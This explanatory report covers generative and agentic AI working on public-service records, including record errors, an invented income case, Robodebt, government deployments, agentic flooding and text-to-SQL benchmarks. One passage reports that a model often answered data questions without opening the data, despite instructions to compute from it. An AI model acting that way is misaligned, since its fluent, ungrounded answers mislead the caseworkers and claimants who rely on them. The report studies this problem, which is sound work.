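# Generative and agentic AI working on institutional records: reliability, audit and human oversight in public services

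## What changes when a language model works on existing records

An institutional record is information that an organisation keeps about a person, case or transaction and relies on when it decides or acts. Examples include benefit histories, social workers' case files, rent accounts and transcripts of interviews with claimants. Public bodies have processed such records by computer for decades, mostly with programs that apply fixed rules to columns of dates and amounts. Some now also use language models, AI systems that produce text, code or commands by predicting what should follow their input. A language model can work on the free text in a file as well as the columns, and it can also write to the file if the institution connects it to the right software.

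How well any of this goes depends first on the state of the records.

### Why records are imperfect

Hardly anyone writes a case file with a later search or summary in mind. The statistician David Hand, in *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (2018), calls administrative data "data exhaust", meaning what is left over after an organisation has used it to run itself. An office asks about income to calculate this month's payment, and the entry only has to make sense to the person doing the calculation. Hand was writing for statisticians who reuse such data, and he grants that it is timely and often shows what people did rather than what they would claim in a survey. But the problems he lists affect any later reader. Organisations change their definitions to suit their operations, so one column can mean different things before and after a reform. Different parts of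 the same organisation may also run different database systems.

Records also go out of date. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions checks a sample of benefit claims every year. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 24 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, were for the wrong amount, as were 18 in 100 for Housing Benefit, which helps with rent. A wrong payment does not always mean a wrong record, and the department attributes about two-thirds of all the money it overpays to fraud. Still, many wrong payments arise because a claimant's earnings, household or savings change and the file is not updated. Some gaps in records are decades old. Some people's National Insurance records still lack years they were due under a scheme that ran from 1978 to 2010 and protected the State Pensions of people with caring responsibilities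 at home.

Staff also cannot see some of the facts their institution holds. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes benefit systems that do not let staff at the Department for Work and Pensions see everything it knows about a claimant at once. The department estimated that it had overpaid £73 million in 2024-25 because it failed to count income from other benefits. At one service centre, auditors saw that staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match two records of the same person. Repairs are slow, according to *Use of AI in government* (2025) by the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for Parliament. Of the 72 highest-risk old systems that the UK government had singled out for attention, 21 still had no money for the work. The committee concluded that old technology and poor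 data were putting the adoption of AI at risk.

Most files mix tables with prose. A table may contain an income figure and a date, while the reason for the figure is in a caseworker's note that no payment program has ever processed.

### An invented case

Several of these faults occur together in the following invented case. A claimant receives housing support, which falls by 50 pence for each pound of monthly income. The claimant's file has two income rows.

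| Monthly income | Effective from | Entered on |
|---|---|---|
| £1,240 | 1 March | 5 July |
| £980 | 1 June | 10 June |

An interview note explains the drop: a cut in the claimant's working hours.

The correct current figure is £980, because it took effect later than £1,240. The £1,240 row was entered late, after the £980 row, so it appears on top when the rows are sorted by date of entry. If the office used that figure, it would reduce the support by £620 a month instead of £490, and the claimant would receive £130 a month less than they should.

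Each row was correct for some period, and neither has a typing error or an impossible date that a validation check could catch. A payment based on £1,240 would therefore be a silent error, a wrong result that looks right and produces no warning.

### From answering to acting

A language model can draw only on patterns from its training and the text in its input. The claimant's file is in neither, so the surrounding software has to find stored records or passages and place them in the input, a step known as retrieval. In the invented case, retrieval might deliver both income rows and the interview note, or only the £1,240 row. A model that receives only that row cannot detect that another exists, however capable it is.

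A language model's output may be text for a caseworker or a tool call, which is a structured command to other software, such as a database query or an instruction to send a letter. To query a database, the model produces a command containing, for example, a claimant number and the name of a table. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another command or an answer. A language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps in this way is an agent.

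The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* draws the line in much the same place. Generative AI can describe a piece of work, and agentic AI can attempt it. The guide then distinguishes four levels of autonomy, with the scheduling of a meeting as its example, and they transfer easily to the housing-support file:

- **Assistive.** The software suggests £980 as the current income and a caseworker enters it.
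- **Semi-autonomous.** It drafts the correction and waits for approval.
- **High autonomy.** It makes the correction under delegated permission, logs it and notifies the caseworker.
- **Adaptive autonomy.** It watches for new income reports, corrects the file within set limits and passes the odd cases to a person.

The same model could operate at any of these levels, depending on which tools the institution has connected and what it permits the model to do with them.

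### Four operations on a record

RIMPA's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a blog post for Australian records professionals, lists what an agent may do beyond answering a question: locate records across several systems, apply rules on how long to keep them, start workflows such as disposal or release, and document its own actions. For a file about a person, it helps to separate four operations, because each has different inputs, outputs and ways of failing.

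A language model used to find records takes a question and returns a set of records or passages. The typical failure is a missing item, which RIMPA calls completeness risk. This can happen even when a query runs exactly as written. For example, a query for the most recently entered income row returns £1,240 and leaves out any other income rows.

When a language model summarises records, it produces a short text that a busy caseworker may use in place of the file. The summary can fail by omission, leaving out a fact in the source that matters to the decision, such as the cut in hours in the invented file. It can also fail by fabrication, stating something the source does not support. Attributing the lower income in that file to a change of employer would be a plausible fabrication.

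A language model can add to a record by writing a note of an interview or telephone call. The note stays in the file, so any mistakes in it will be there for later readers. Suppose a model wrote a note of an interview about a claimant's working hours. A caseworker who opens the file a year later needs to know whether the claimant gave the explanation in the note or the model inferred it from a remark. Information about where a statement came from and who or what wrote it is called its provenance.

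**Changing records or triggering action.** Here the output is a state change, meaning an action that alters a record or has an effect outside the model. The Government of Canada gives sending, publishing, approving, spending and updating records as examples. An agent might overwrite £980 with £1,240, or leave both rows unchanged and send the claimant a letter about reduced support.

An agent can perform all four in a single run, so within minutes an incomplete search can become the basis for a letter to a claimant. A mistake tends to do more harm at later steps. A caseworker can repeat a search without harming anyone, but a claimant who has read the letter may already have fallen behind on the rent or borrowed money because of it.

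### Rules, risk scores and language models

Public bodies automated decisions about people long before language models, and each generation of automation has had its own pattern of error. The oldest is the fixed rule, a calculation set out in advance, such as the reduction of 50 pence in the pound. The same inputs always give the same output, and anyone can use the rule to check the result by hand. If the rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way wherever it applies.

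Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, is the best-known case. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's account of how it worked. The welfare department had for years compared the income that people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed mismatches manually, covering about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the recipients and, where necessary, asked employers for detailed pay information. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, usually online. If the recipient gave no satisfactory explanation, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights of the employment period. It treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight, although the law required the actual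 income.

In a hypothetical case, a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study and claims support for the other half, with no earnings. The calculation spreads the income evenly over the whole year, so it assigns $1,000 to each fortnight in which the person truthfully declared nothing, and a debt follows. Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had this kind of work history.

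Few recipients with earnings had the steady pay that averaging needs to give the right answer. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit data for the inquiry, reported in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that among those with earnings, the share with stable income over a year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. The rule was wrong about the fortnightly income of nearly everyone with earnings, and wrong in the same way each time. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

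When many decisions share the same fault, they can at least be corrected in the same way. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) records that the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, which it could do because the debts shared one identifiable defect. The shared defect did not make the remedy quick, since heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016 and the practice continued until November 2019. The cost is still growing. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions*, puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

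A statistical risk score, by contrast, comes from a model that analysts fit to past cases. The model estimates how likely a new case is to have some property, such as fraud. Since May 2022 Britain's benefits ministry has scored requests for advances of Universal Credit. If a score passes a threshold, the system pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker, who decides. Such a model will always flag some honest people and miss some dishonest ones, so the useful questions are about rates. The National Audit Office reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample, and that it referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals. Analysts could find this out because every claim is scored on the same scale and they could count referrals by group. Even so, they had the data to test only age among the nine characteristics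 that equality law protects.

A language model has no written formula to inspect and often produces no single number to count. Its output depends on everything in the input, including the phrasing, which differs from one case file to the next. Errors can therefore appear in one file but not in a nearly identical one, and can appear and disappear within the same file.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured that second effect in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks and ran every task five times. One set covers general assistance, such as web research. The other simulates customer service, in which an agent talks to a user, consults a database and issues refunds or changes bookings. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where the provider allowed it. They define consistency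 on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds, and then average over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

Consistency was low for every model, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models had improved in other respects. They broke fewer of the customer-service rules, and their stated confidence matched their results better. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Neither set of tasks involves public records, and the customer-service set has only 26 tasks, so the scores do not transfer to a benefits office. But the customer-service tasks also involve a database, a policy and payments, so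 the inconsistency is still a concern for benefits work.

By this measure, Robodebt's averaging would score a perfect 1 for any recipient, because it gave the same wrong answer on every run. An agent that succeeds four times in five is far more accurate but scores 0.36. Even so, the agent's mistakes are in some ways harder for an institution to find. One recipient with a set of payslips could expose the flaw in the averaging method used for everyone, but a caseworker who finds a misread income row in one file still does not know which other files contain one.

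Language models can also have uniform faults. A model might favour the latest entry in every file that has a late one, and an institution that uses the same model in all its offices would repeat the mistake in each of them. Older methods also remain in use alongside language models. In the housing-support case, a model might pick out the current income and pass it to a fixed rule for the calculation. On one run it connects the interview note with the June row and passes on £980. On another, perhaps after a caseworker has phrased the request differently, it passes on £1,240, and the rule correctly applies its calculation to that figure and takes off £620.

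## Where public services use these systems and what they let them do

Public bodies mostly use language models to answer questions and to write drafts that an employee then checks. A few let models take small steps in a workflow, such as assigning a complaint to a member of staff. Journalists have also reported that the US state of Kansas makes automatic decisions on unemployment claims, but those decisions probably do not come from a language model. The table lists six systems, starting with the one allowed to do the least.

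| System | What it works on | What it produces | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat (UK) | Published guidance | Answers to the public | Nobody before the user reads the answer | Experimental in August 2025 |
| Discharge summaries (England) | Patient records | Draft summary | Clinician | On trial in August 2025 |
| Justice Transcribe (England and Wales) | Probation meetings | Transcript and notes | Probation officer | Intended for 12,000 officers |
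| Minute, now becoming Local Transcribe (England) | Council meetings and appointments | Draft notes | Council officer | Pilots in 2025, new version in development in July 2026 |
| Complaints agent (Texas) | Complaints to the transport department | Case assignments | Not stated | Pilot |
| Unemployment insurance (Kansas) | Benefit claims | Decisions on some claims | Human adjudicators handle the rest | In full use since November 2024 |

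### Answering questions from the public

GOV.UK Chat is one of the AI Exemplars, a set of projects that the British government chose in 2025 to test AI in public services. According to the government's *AI Exemplars programme* page, it takes a question, finds relevant pages on the government's website and writes an answer from them. A chatbot of this kind could explain how income affects a benefit, but it does not open the claimant's file, so it cannot give them the income figure the office is using. A wrong answer does not change the record, but it can still cost someone money, for instance if it persuades them not to apply.

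Chatbots are also the most common public-facing use in American state governments. *Beyond Generation* (2026), from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, reports that 23% of these officers had chatbots or virtual agents running at scale in 2025. In the same research, 75% had serious concerns about using generative AI in direct services to citizens, and accuracy was among the main ones.

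### Drafting for staff

A hospital discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what care should follow. One of the UK government's AI exemplars drafts these summaries inside the NHS Federated Data Platform, which brings together health service data in England. The Government Digital Service's post *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025) cites it as a tool built with an industry partner. Clinicians keep final control of the text. The tool was still on trial in August 2025, and Neowin's *UK government unveils new AI tools to cut public sector paperwork* reported that any wider rollout would depend on how well it performed.

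Minute transcribes meetings, drafts a summary and includes tools for correcting the result. Computer Weekly's *Labour puts Humphrey AI to work for council admin* reported a pilot in 25 councils, while the government's *Frontline services* page gives 22. The housing and local government ministry is adapting Minute into Local Transcribe, which turns conversations into case notes for council officers to review and edit. According to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), the ministry was still building the tool with councils in July.

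Justice Transcribe uses the same technology. It is meant for probation officers' meetings with offenders, not for courtrooms. Neowin reported that all 12,000 probation officers would use it and that it was expected to halve the time they spend organising notes.

An officer who checks one of these notes attended the meeting, so they can compare the draft with what they remember. But someone who relies on a model's summary of an interview they did not conduct, as can happen in the Home Office's asylum pilots, can check it only against the transcript.

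General office assistants are harder to classify by use, because each employee decides what to give them and what to ask for. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, works inside email, documents and video calls. One clinician might use it to tidy up a rota and another to summarise a patient's correspondence. Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, reported the largest such deployment among the British examples here. In the same month, the health service announced what Aldane (2026), in *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*, described as a major rollout of new AI tools to cut waiting times. A licence count shows how many people can use the software, but not how many use it on patient records.

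### Acting within limits

NASCIO describes five phases that a state may go through, and places the "subtle tipping point" into agentic AI at the third. In that phase, the software files a help ticket after a conversation, fills in a form from data it has collected, or routes a document for approval, and a person reviews or approves what it does. In the fourth phase, it manages a case across several systems, for example by guiding an application from intake to decision, while people handle exceptions and keep final authority. In the fifth, it starts work without being asked, such as contacting citizens who need to act.

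Eight states reported having some agentic tools in production. NASCIO does not name these states or describe their tools, and most of the projects it does name were not yet in production by March 2026. Alaska was considering an agent for its online portal that could complete multi-step transactions for users, including eligibility checks. Tennessee was looking to buy finance and personnel software that could detect payroll anomalies and possible fraud. Delaware had opened a test environment. Virginia's governor had ordered a pilot in which an agent scans regulations for conflicts with statute, a task that involves no records about people.

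Texas's transport department is piloting an agent connected to its complaint management system to see whether it can improve how the department assigns cases, balances workloads and resolves complaints. Misassigning a complaint is much less serious than stopping someone's benefit, and staff can usually correct it.

NASCIO also expects many states to start using agentic AI without clearly deciding to. A supplier adds a feature to a chatbot the state already has, or a manager lets an existing tool send something it used to only draft. A purchase record or a list of approved products might not show that the tool's permissions had changed.

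### Does a language model decide claims in Kansas?

Adjudication in unemployment insurance means deciding whether a claimant qualifies. Some of this is arithmetic, such as checking whether past wages were high enough, but some requires judgement, such as deciding whether someone had a good reason to leave a job.

*State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026), which draws on an article in the trade publication Route Fifty, describes an "AI-enabled" platform in Kansas. It reports that machines handle call transcription and "auto-adjudication", leaving staff with the cases that need human judgement. A reader could easily conclude that an AI model reads claims and rules on them.

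The other evidence points towards fixed rules. StateTech's *How Kansas Used AI, Cloud and Data to Modernize Constituent Services* (2026) reports a talk by the state's labor secretary, Amber Shultz. It lists the department's uses of AI as chatbots, transcription and help with writing software, and does not mention adjudication among them. The state asked for bids in early 2021, before generative AI was a major consideration for most government agencies. One bidder's presentation, Tata Consultancy Services' *Video Demonstration Notes for Kansas Department of Labor Unemployment Insurance System* (2021), is still on the department's website. It describes a platform that has a component for business rules and includes adjudication among its automated functions. It also shows the screen where a human adjudicator would work through assigned cases.

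The Kansas Department of Labor still employs adjudicators. Its staffing plan for 2026 calls for 20 to 25 of them in normal times and at least 35 in a severe downturn, and it does not mention AI. Rules written in advance probably settle the straightforward claims, and staff decide the others. This is an inference, because a bid shows only what a company offered, and the department could have added a language model after the launch in November 2024. If this is right, Kansas uses the older, rule-based kind of automation.

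### The case for adoption

Kansas illustrates why governments want automation. In March 2020, new unemployment claims there rose from 1,820 to more than 55,000 in two weeks, according to the Kansas Department of Labor. The department's system dated from the 1970s, was available only about 65% of the time, and required staff to memorise hundreds of codes. StateTech reports that nearly 90% of users now complete their business online and that training a new representative takes two weeks, down from eight. The department recently met key federal performance targets for the first time since 2005. Most of this improvement probably came from replacing five awkwardly connected systems with one, and Shultz credits AI with only part of it. Still, people who lose their jobs need money that week, so a correct decision three months later helps them much less.

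The second argument for using these systems is that they could save staff time. According to the British government's *Frontline services* page, social workers spend about 80% of their time at computers and 20% with people. If that figure is even roughly right, a tool that did a quarter of the computer work would double the time available for families.

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a government technology centre in Berlin, makes the most ambitious version of the argument, which concerns access to services. It observes that earlier digital reforms put forms online but left the organisation behind them much the same. Some governments have since tried to group services around life events, so that parents can register a birth and claim leave in one place. The paper describes a single mother whom this approach fails. She is not a citizen, gives birth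 away from her home jurisdiction, and has insecure housing and urgent medical needs. No one has designed a bundle of services for her situation, and doing so would be expensive, since redesigning services for major life events has cost millions of euros even in Estonia.

On this view, an agent removes the need to design each combination in advance. It could work out which services she needs, explain them in her language, and detect when she is stuck on a form and offer a call. Once the agent exists, serving one more unusual case costs almost nothing. In the back office, other agents would process messy data, decide cases against performance targets and pass only the unusual ones to staff. Ilves and colleagues expect processing times and administrative costs to collapse as a result, with everything open to audit. They also think waiting is risky, because governments that spend heavily to catch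 up with today's technology may find it already out of date.

This plan has considerable merit, because the fair comparison for an AI system is the service people get now, which has queues and lost letters and often treats people with complicated lives worst. But the plan depends on agents recognising unusual cases. The invented housing-support file looks routine, and an agent that misread it would have no reason to pass it on. The paper offers little help with this problem. It describes its view of the technology's reliability as relatively optimistic and leaves AI safety, ethics and regulation to other work. It also concedes that many current efforts to transform government with AI are bound to fail.

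### How much time office assistants save

Computer Weekly reported that early government tests of Minute found officials saved an hour of administration for every hour-long meeting. That is plausible for someone who would otherwise have typed up full notes, but much less so for someone who would have jotted down three action points.

The best-known British figure for a general assistant comes from the Government Digital Service, which gave Copilot to about 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In a later NHS trial with about 30,000 staff, the average was 43 minutes. Australia ran a trial in the first half of 2024 with more than 7,600 public servants in about 60 agencies. Participants estimated that they saved up to an hour a day on tasks such as summarising documents and preparing first drafts.

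All of these numbers are users' own estimates. People are poor at judging how long a task would have taken without a tool, and volunteers who like new software may overestimate the time it saves.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade distributed 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024. It asked users to keep diaries, watched some of them do set tasks, and compared their results with those of colleagues who had no licence. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They made slides several minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in a spreadsheet, although users' diaries had recorded time savings on that kind of work. Most users were satisfied with the tool, but the department found no robust evidence that the time saved was making anyone more productive.

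The two kinds of result can both be true. A caseworker may save 26 minutes on emails and then spend that time correcting a chart or doing a task that does not shorten the queue. None of these trials measured whether a benefits office settles more claims correctly each week, which is what the office needs to know. They also tested software from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the spreadsheet result in particular may no longer hold.

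National projections have gone well beyond this evidence. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticises the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" from digitisation. The committee worries partly that officials will express more optimism if they see it rewarded more than achievement.

### Pressure from rising demand

Members of the public have the same tools. Someone who once gave up on a complaint because it needed three pages of legal argument can now produce them in a minute. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies what happens when many people do this at once. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a government service. Its definition of an agent is broad enough to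 include an ordinary chatbot with web search.

People tend to apply for something when they expect the benefit to exceed the trouble of applying. Many services have stayed within budget because applying was so much trouble, and some governments have tolerated or even maintained the difficulty for that reason. If AI makes applying easier, more people apply, including people who were entitled all along.

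Schmitz and colleagues searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries for cases where AI had changed demand for public services. Language models found and coded candidate cases, and people checked them. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 in 11 jurisdictions met these criteria. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of these cases, and only third parties did in the other 26.

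Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, with half showing both. In 87%, AI made legally sophisticated text easy to produce, and people then submitted it by hand. Some German social courts attribute much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Most people in the dataset acted in good faith, but some in Brazil sought disability benefits with medical certificates fabricated by AI.

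Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges, and they note that some began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They do argue that any rival explanation would have to account for independent mistakes by many different observers. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a surge could enter the dataset only if someone had blamed AI for it, and officials who read the same news may settle on the same explanation. The method also misses any surge whose cause nobody has named in public, so the true number could be higher or lower.

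Court filings themselves provide firmer evidence of AI use. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal civil courts. It used a test for AI-like drafting, calibrated on complaints from before the tools existed. A net 13.9% of later complaints not written on standard forms showed signs of AI drafting. Those complaints cited far more law, but judges were more likely to dismiss them, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. The test cannot detect AI used only for research or translation, so total use is probably higher.

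An office that has to answer every request must read more when submissions get longer, whether or not they have merit. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded by introducing AI tools, for example to sort public comments or detect forged certificates. Nearly all of these tools handled one step of a process. In 14 cases governments made applying harder instead, which is quicker to arrange but tends to deter poorer and less confident applicants first. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate, but it gives a manager with a growing queue a reason to let a model do more of the work before anyone has measured how often the model is wrong.

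### What the public can find out

Britain has a formal scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for telling people about such systems. Under it, a public body publishes a record for each tool. The record has a short summary for general readers and a longer section on the tool's owner and supplier, the data it uses, its role in decisions, the human oversight and the main risks. Central government departments, and arm's-length bodies that provide services to the public, must publish a record when a tool deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. Bodies can withhold information on grounds such as national security.

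By 23 November 2026 there were 157 records. This number is hard to interpret because one record may describe a small pilot and another a system that handles millions of cases. Some important uses also fall outside the duty to publish. Councils may publish records but do not have to, so residents may not find one for the software that drafted their case notes. A general office assistant can also go unrecorded if the department regards it as a writing aid that does not significantly influence decisions. Whether it does influence them significantly depends on how each caseworker uses it, which the department may not know.

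A minister told Parliament, in reply to written question 44419, that the government does not track the use of models centrally, so members have to ask one department at a time. UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records one department's reply that it used no open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) from developers based in China. The reply leaves out which models the department does use and on which records.

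Some departments could not fully say how their own staff used AI. After a freedom-of-information request, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in these documents and leaves individual employees to verify what AI produces.

Other governments have got somewhat further in listing their uses of AI. In 2025, 84% of American states told NASCIO that they were inventorying theirs, though these inventories are not necessarily public. Since February 2025, Australia has required most federal agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI, but these statements describe an agency's approach in general terms and need not list every tool. In all three countries, the published information covers systems, not individual cases. A claimant who wants to know whether a model summarised their file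 therefore has to ask the office that holds it, and the office can answer only if it kept a record.

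## Finding the right records: search and database queries

Suppose a caseworker asks an AI assistant, "What is this claimant's current income?" If the income is recorded in a database, the model has to turn the question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL. If the answer is in a letter or an interview note, the software searches the documents instead. An agent can both query the database and search the documents.

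### From a question to an answer

The software first has to find the right person. People share names and birthdays, and one person can have two records after a change of surname or a typing error. Separate systems may also write the same reference number differently. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies building agents to query their data, and mismatched identifiers were one of four recurring difficulties. They reproduced all four in a test called the Data Agent Benchmark. In its data on US government contracts, they swapped some characters in the award numbers for lookalikes, such as the letter O for a zero. Agents that were not warned never discovered the swaps, made fewer queries and returned the wrong answer. No error message appeared, because a query that matches two tables on a number usually leaves out rows that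 do not match.

The model then has to choose a table, and an institution may have several that look right. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates the history of invented businesses to produce realistic test databases. One invented coffee shop starts recording customers' choice of milk on the third day. It freezes a copy of the old sales table and adds a milk column to the live one, which is blank for earlier sales. A model could total the shop's sales from the frozen copy, which stops at day three, or take the blanks to mean black coffee when it counts drinks by type of milk. A benefit reform can likewise leave an outdated table next to the current one and a new column that is blank for older claims.

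Document searches have a similar problem. The software ranks passages by how well they match the question and usually passes only the top few to the model. In the invented housing-support case, the interview note mentions a cut in working hours. If the note never uses the word "income", a search for "change of income" could rank it below a standard letter that uses the word six times, and so leave it out of the passages the model receives.

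Even in the right table, column names can mislead. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes business databases in which a column called STATUS appears in seven tables with different possible values. Its hospital database has separate dates for admission, service, billing and when a record takes effect. People misread databases too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports many mistakes in queries that human annotators had written as the correct answers for tests. Some calculated age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which makes a person born in December 1960 66 years old in January 2026, instead of 65. Others ended a date range at midnight at the start of the last day, and so missed almost everything that happened that day.

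When the query runs, the database checks its grammar and whether the named columns exist, but not whether the query fits the question. If a claimant has two address rows, joining the address table to the payment table lists each of that claimant's payments twice and doubles their total. Blank values can also cause errors. Suppose an office wants a list of claimants who owe nothing, and the query selects everyone whose number is `NOT IN` the table of overpayments. If even one row of that table has a blank claimant number, SQL treats the blank as an unknown value that could be anyone's, and the query returns nobody. A caseworker who sees the empty list may conclude that every claimant owes money.

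The last step is to read the result, and some models skip it. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required evidence from files, databases, documents and the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replied without opening any data on 54% of tasks, although it was instructed to compute the answer from the data. Across all the models, answers given without opening the data were right in 7% of runs, compared with 44% when the model had opened it. An answer from memory can be as fluent as one from the file, so a caseworker could not tell them apart by reading them.

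### The income query

The invented case needs only a short query. Suppose the two income rows are in a table named `income` and the claimant's number is 4471.

```sql
SELECT monthly_income
FROM income
WHERE claimant_id = 4471
ORDER BY entered_on DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

This selects the claimant's rows, sorts them with the latest entry first and returns the top one, which is 1240. The correct query differs in one line:

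```sql
SELECT monthly_income
FROM income
WHERE claimant_id = 4471
ORDER BY effective_from DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

It returns 980. Both queries run without error, and both return a single believable number.

If a caseworker enters a pay rise that starts next month, even the second query will return next month's figure today. Adding the condition `effective_from <= CURRENT_DATE` prevents this. The date of entry is also useful, because an auditor needs it to find out what the office had on file on 20 June, when the table held only the £980 row.

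For the same reason, the faulty query gave the right answer for most of June. The two queries returned the same figure until 5 July, when someone entered the £1,240 row. A tester who compared them before then would have passed both.

### Execution accuracy and its limits

Most text-to-SQL tests make exactly this kind of comparison. The tester runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database, and counts the model's query as correct if the results match. The share of correct queries is the execution accuracy. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, define it for *N* questions as

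EX = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**[R(Ŷᵢ) ≡ R(Yᵢ*)]

where Ŷᵢ is the model's query for question *i*, Yᵢ* is the reference query, and R stands for the rows that a query returns. The bracketed term is 1 if the two sets of rows match, in any order, and 0 if they differ. Comparing results is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, because there are many correct ways to write the same query. But a match on one database on one day does not guarantee a match after the next entry.

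Mishra and colleagues tried to measure this gap with a benchmark of 550 questions on six synthetic databases, which have 10 to 177 tables each and were built for Oracle, a commercial database system. They define silent divergence as a query that passes the execution test but either gives the same result as a deliberately wrong query or breaks a stated requirement when run on altered data. For automatic scoring, they used a much looser measure that mostly counts passing queries whose text differs from the reference. More than 90% of the passing queries from OpenAI's GPT-4o diverged by that measure, but most of them may be correct, so the figure is weak evidence of errors. The researchers did not confirm any cases under the strict definition.

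They found that GPT-4o failed on 243 questions. In 170 of these, the query ran but returned the wrong result, while the database rejected the query in only 43. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models write broken SQL even less often. Brown (2026), in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, tested 28 models for the database company ClickHouse and found that only four had any failures from runtime errors. This is progress, but it means that nearly all the remaining mistakes produce no database error.

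### Why benchmark scores differ so much

Published scores for 2026 range from about 16% to 94%, which makes it hard to say how good these systems are. One way to make sense of the range is to compare a single model's scores across tests, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was evaluated on four of them.

Each question in UC Berkeley and Hasura PromptQL's *Data Agent Benchmark* requires data from at least two databases, and most questions also involve damaged identifiers or figures embedded in text. The March 2026 version had 54 questions on 12 datasets, and Ma and colleagues have since enlarged it to 104 questions on 17. The main score is the share of questions an agent answers correctly on the first attempt, averaged over five trials and then over datasets.

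EntSQL has 1,066 questions about a company's finance, treasury, staff and other records. Nearly all depend on internal rules, such as how the company defines revenue growth, that the model can find only in an accompanying document.

For *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a complete fictional company and asked nine models 33 questions, three times each, about its sales, support tickets and recorded calls. The models had to find out for themselves which systems existed and what they contained. The company also has internal databases with deliberately planted dirty values, such as inconsistent capital letters and placeholder text, but the published comparison does not cover them.

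| Test | Main difficulty | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntSQL | Company rules in long documents | 15.9% | 15.9% | Liao and colleagues |
| Data Agent Benchmark | Several databases with messy data | 48% | 57% (GPT-5.5) | Ma and colleagues |
| Era by Eon | Unfamiliar business systems | 63.6% | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) | Gruenbaum and colleagues |
| ESQ-Bench | Large databases with obscure names | 64.9% | 64.9% | Mishra and colleagues |

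The same model therefore scores from 16% to 65%, and most of that range must come from differences between the tests. One large factor is the knowledge a question requires. On EntSQL, the best system scored 6.8% with only the question and a description of the database, 15.9% with the full document, and 21.4% when experts had picked out the relevant rules. Human experts answered a sample of 212 questions under the same three conditions and scored 33.5%, 46.2% and 84.0%. Even with the full document, experts were wrong more than half the time, and the extracted rules raised their score far more than the best system's.

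Scoring also affects the results. EntSQL's reference queries are long, and one wrong filter can make the whole result wrong. The Data Agent Benchmark is more lenient because its scripts accept a response that contains the right answer even if it also contains wrong statements. Most of the EntSQL systems had only one attempt at writing a query, while agents on the Data Agent Benchmark could look at results and try again.

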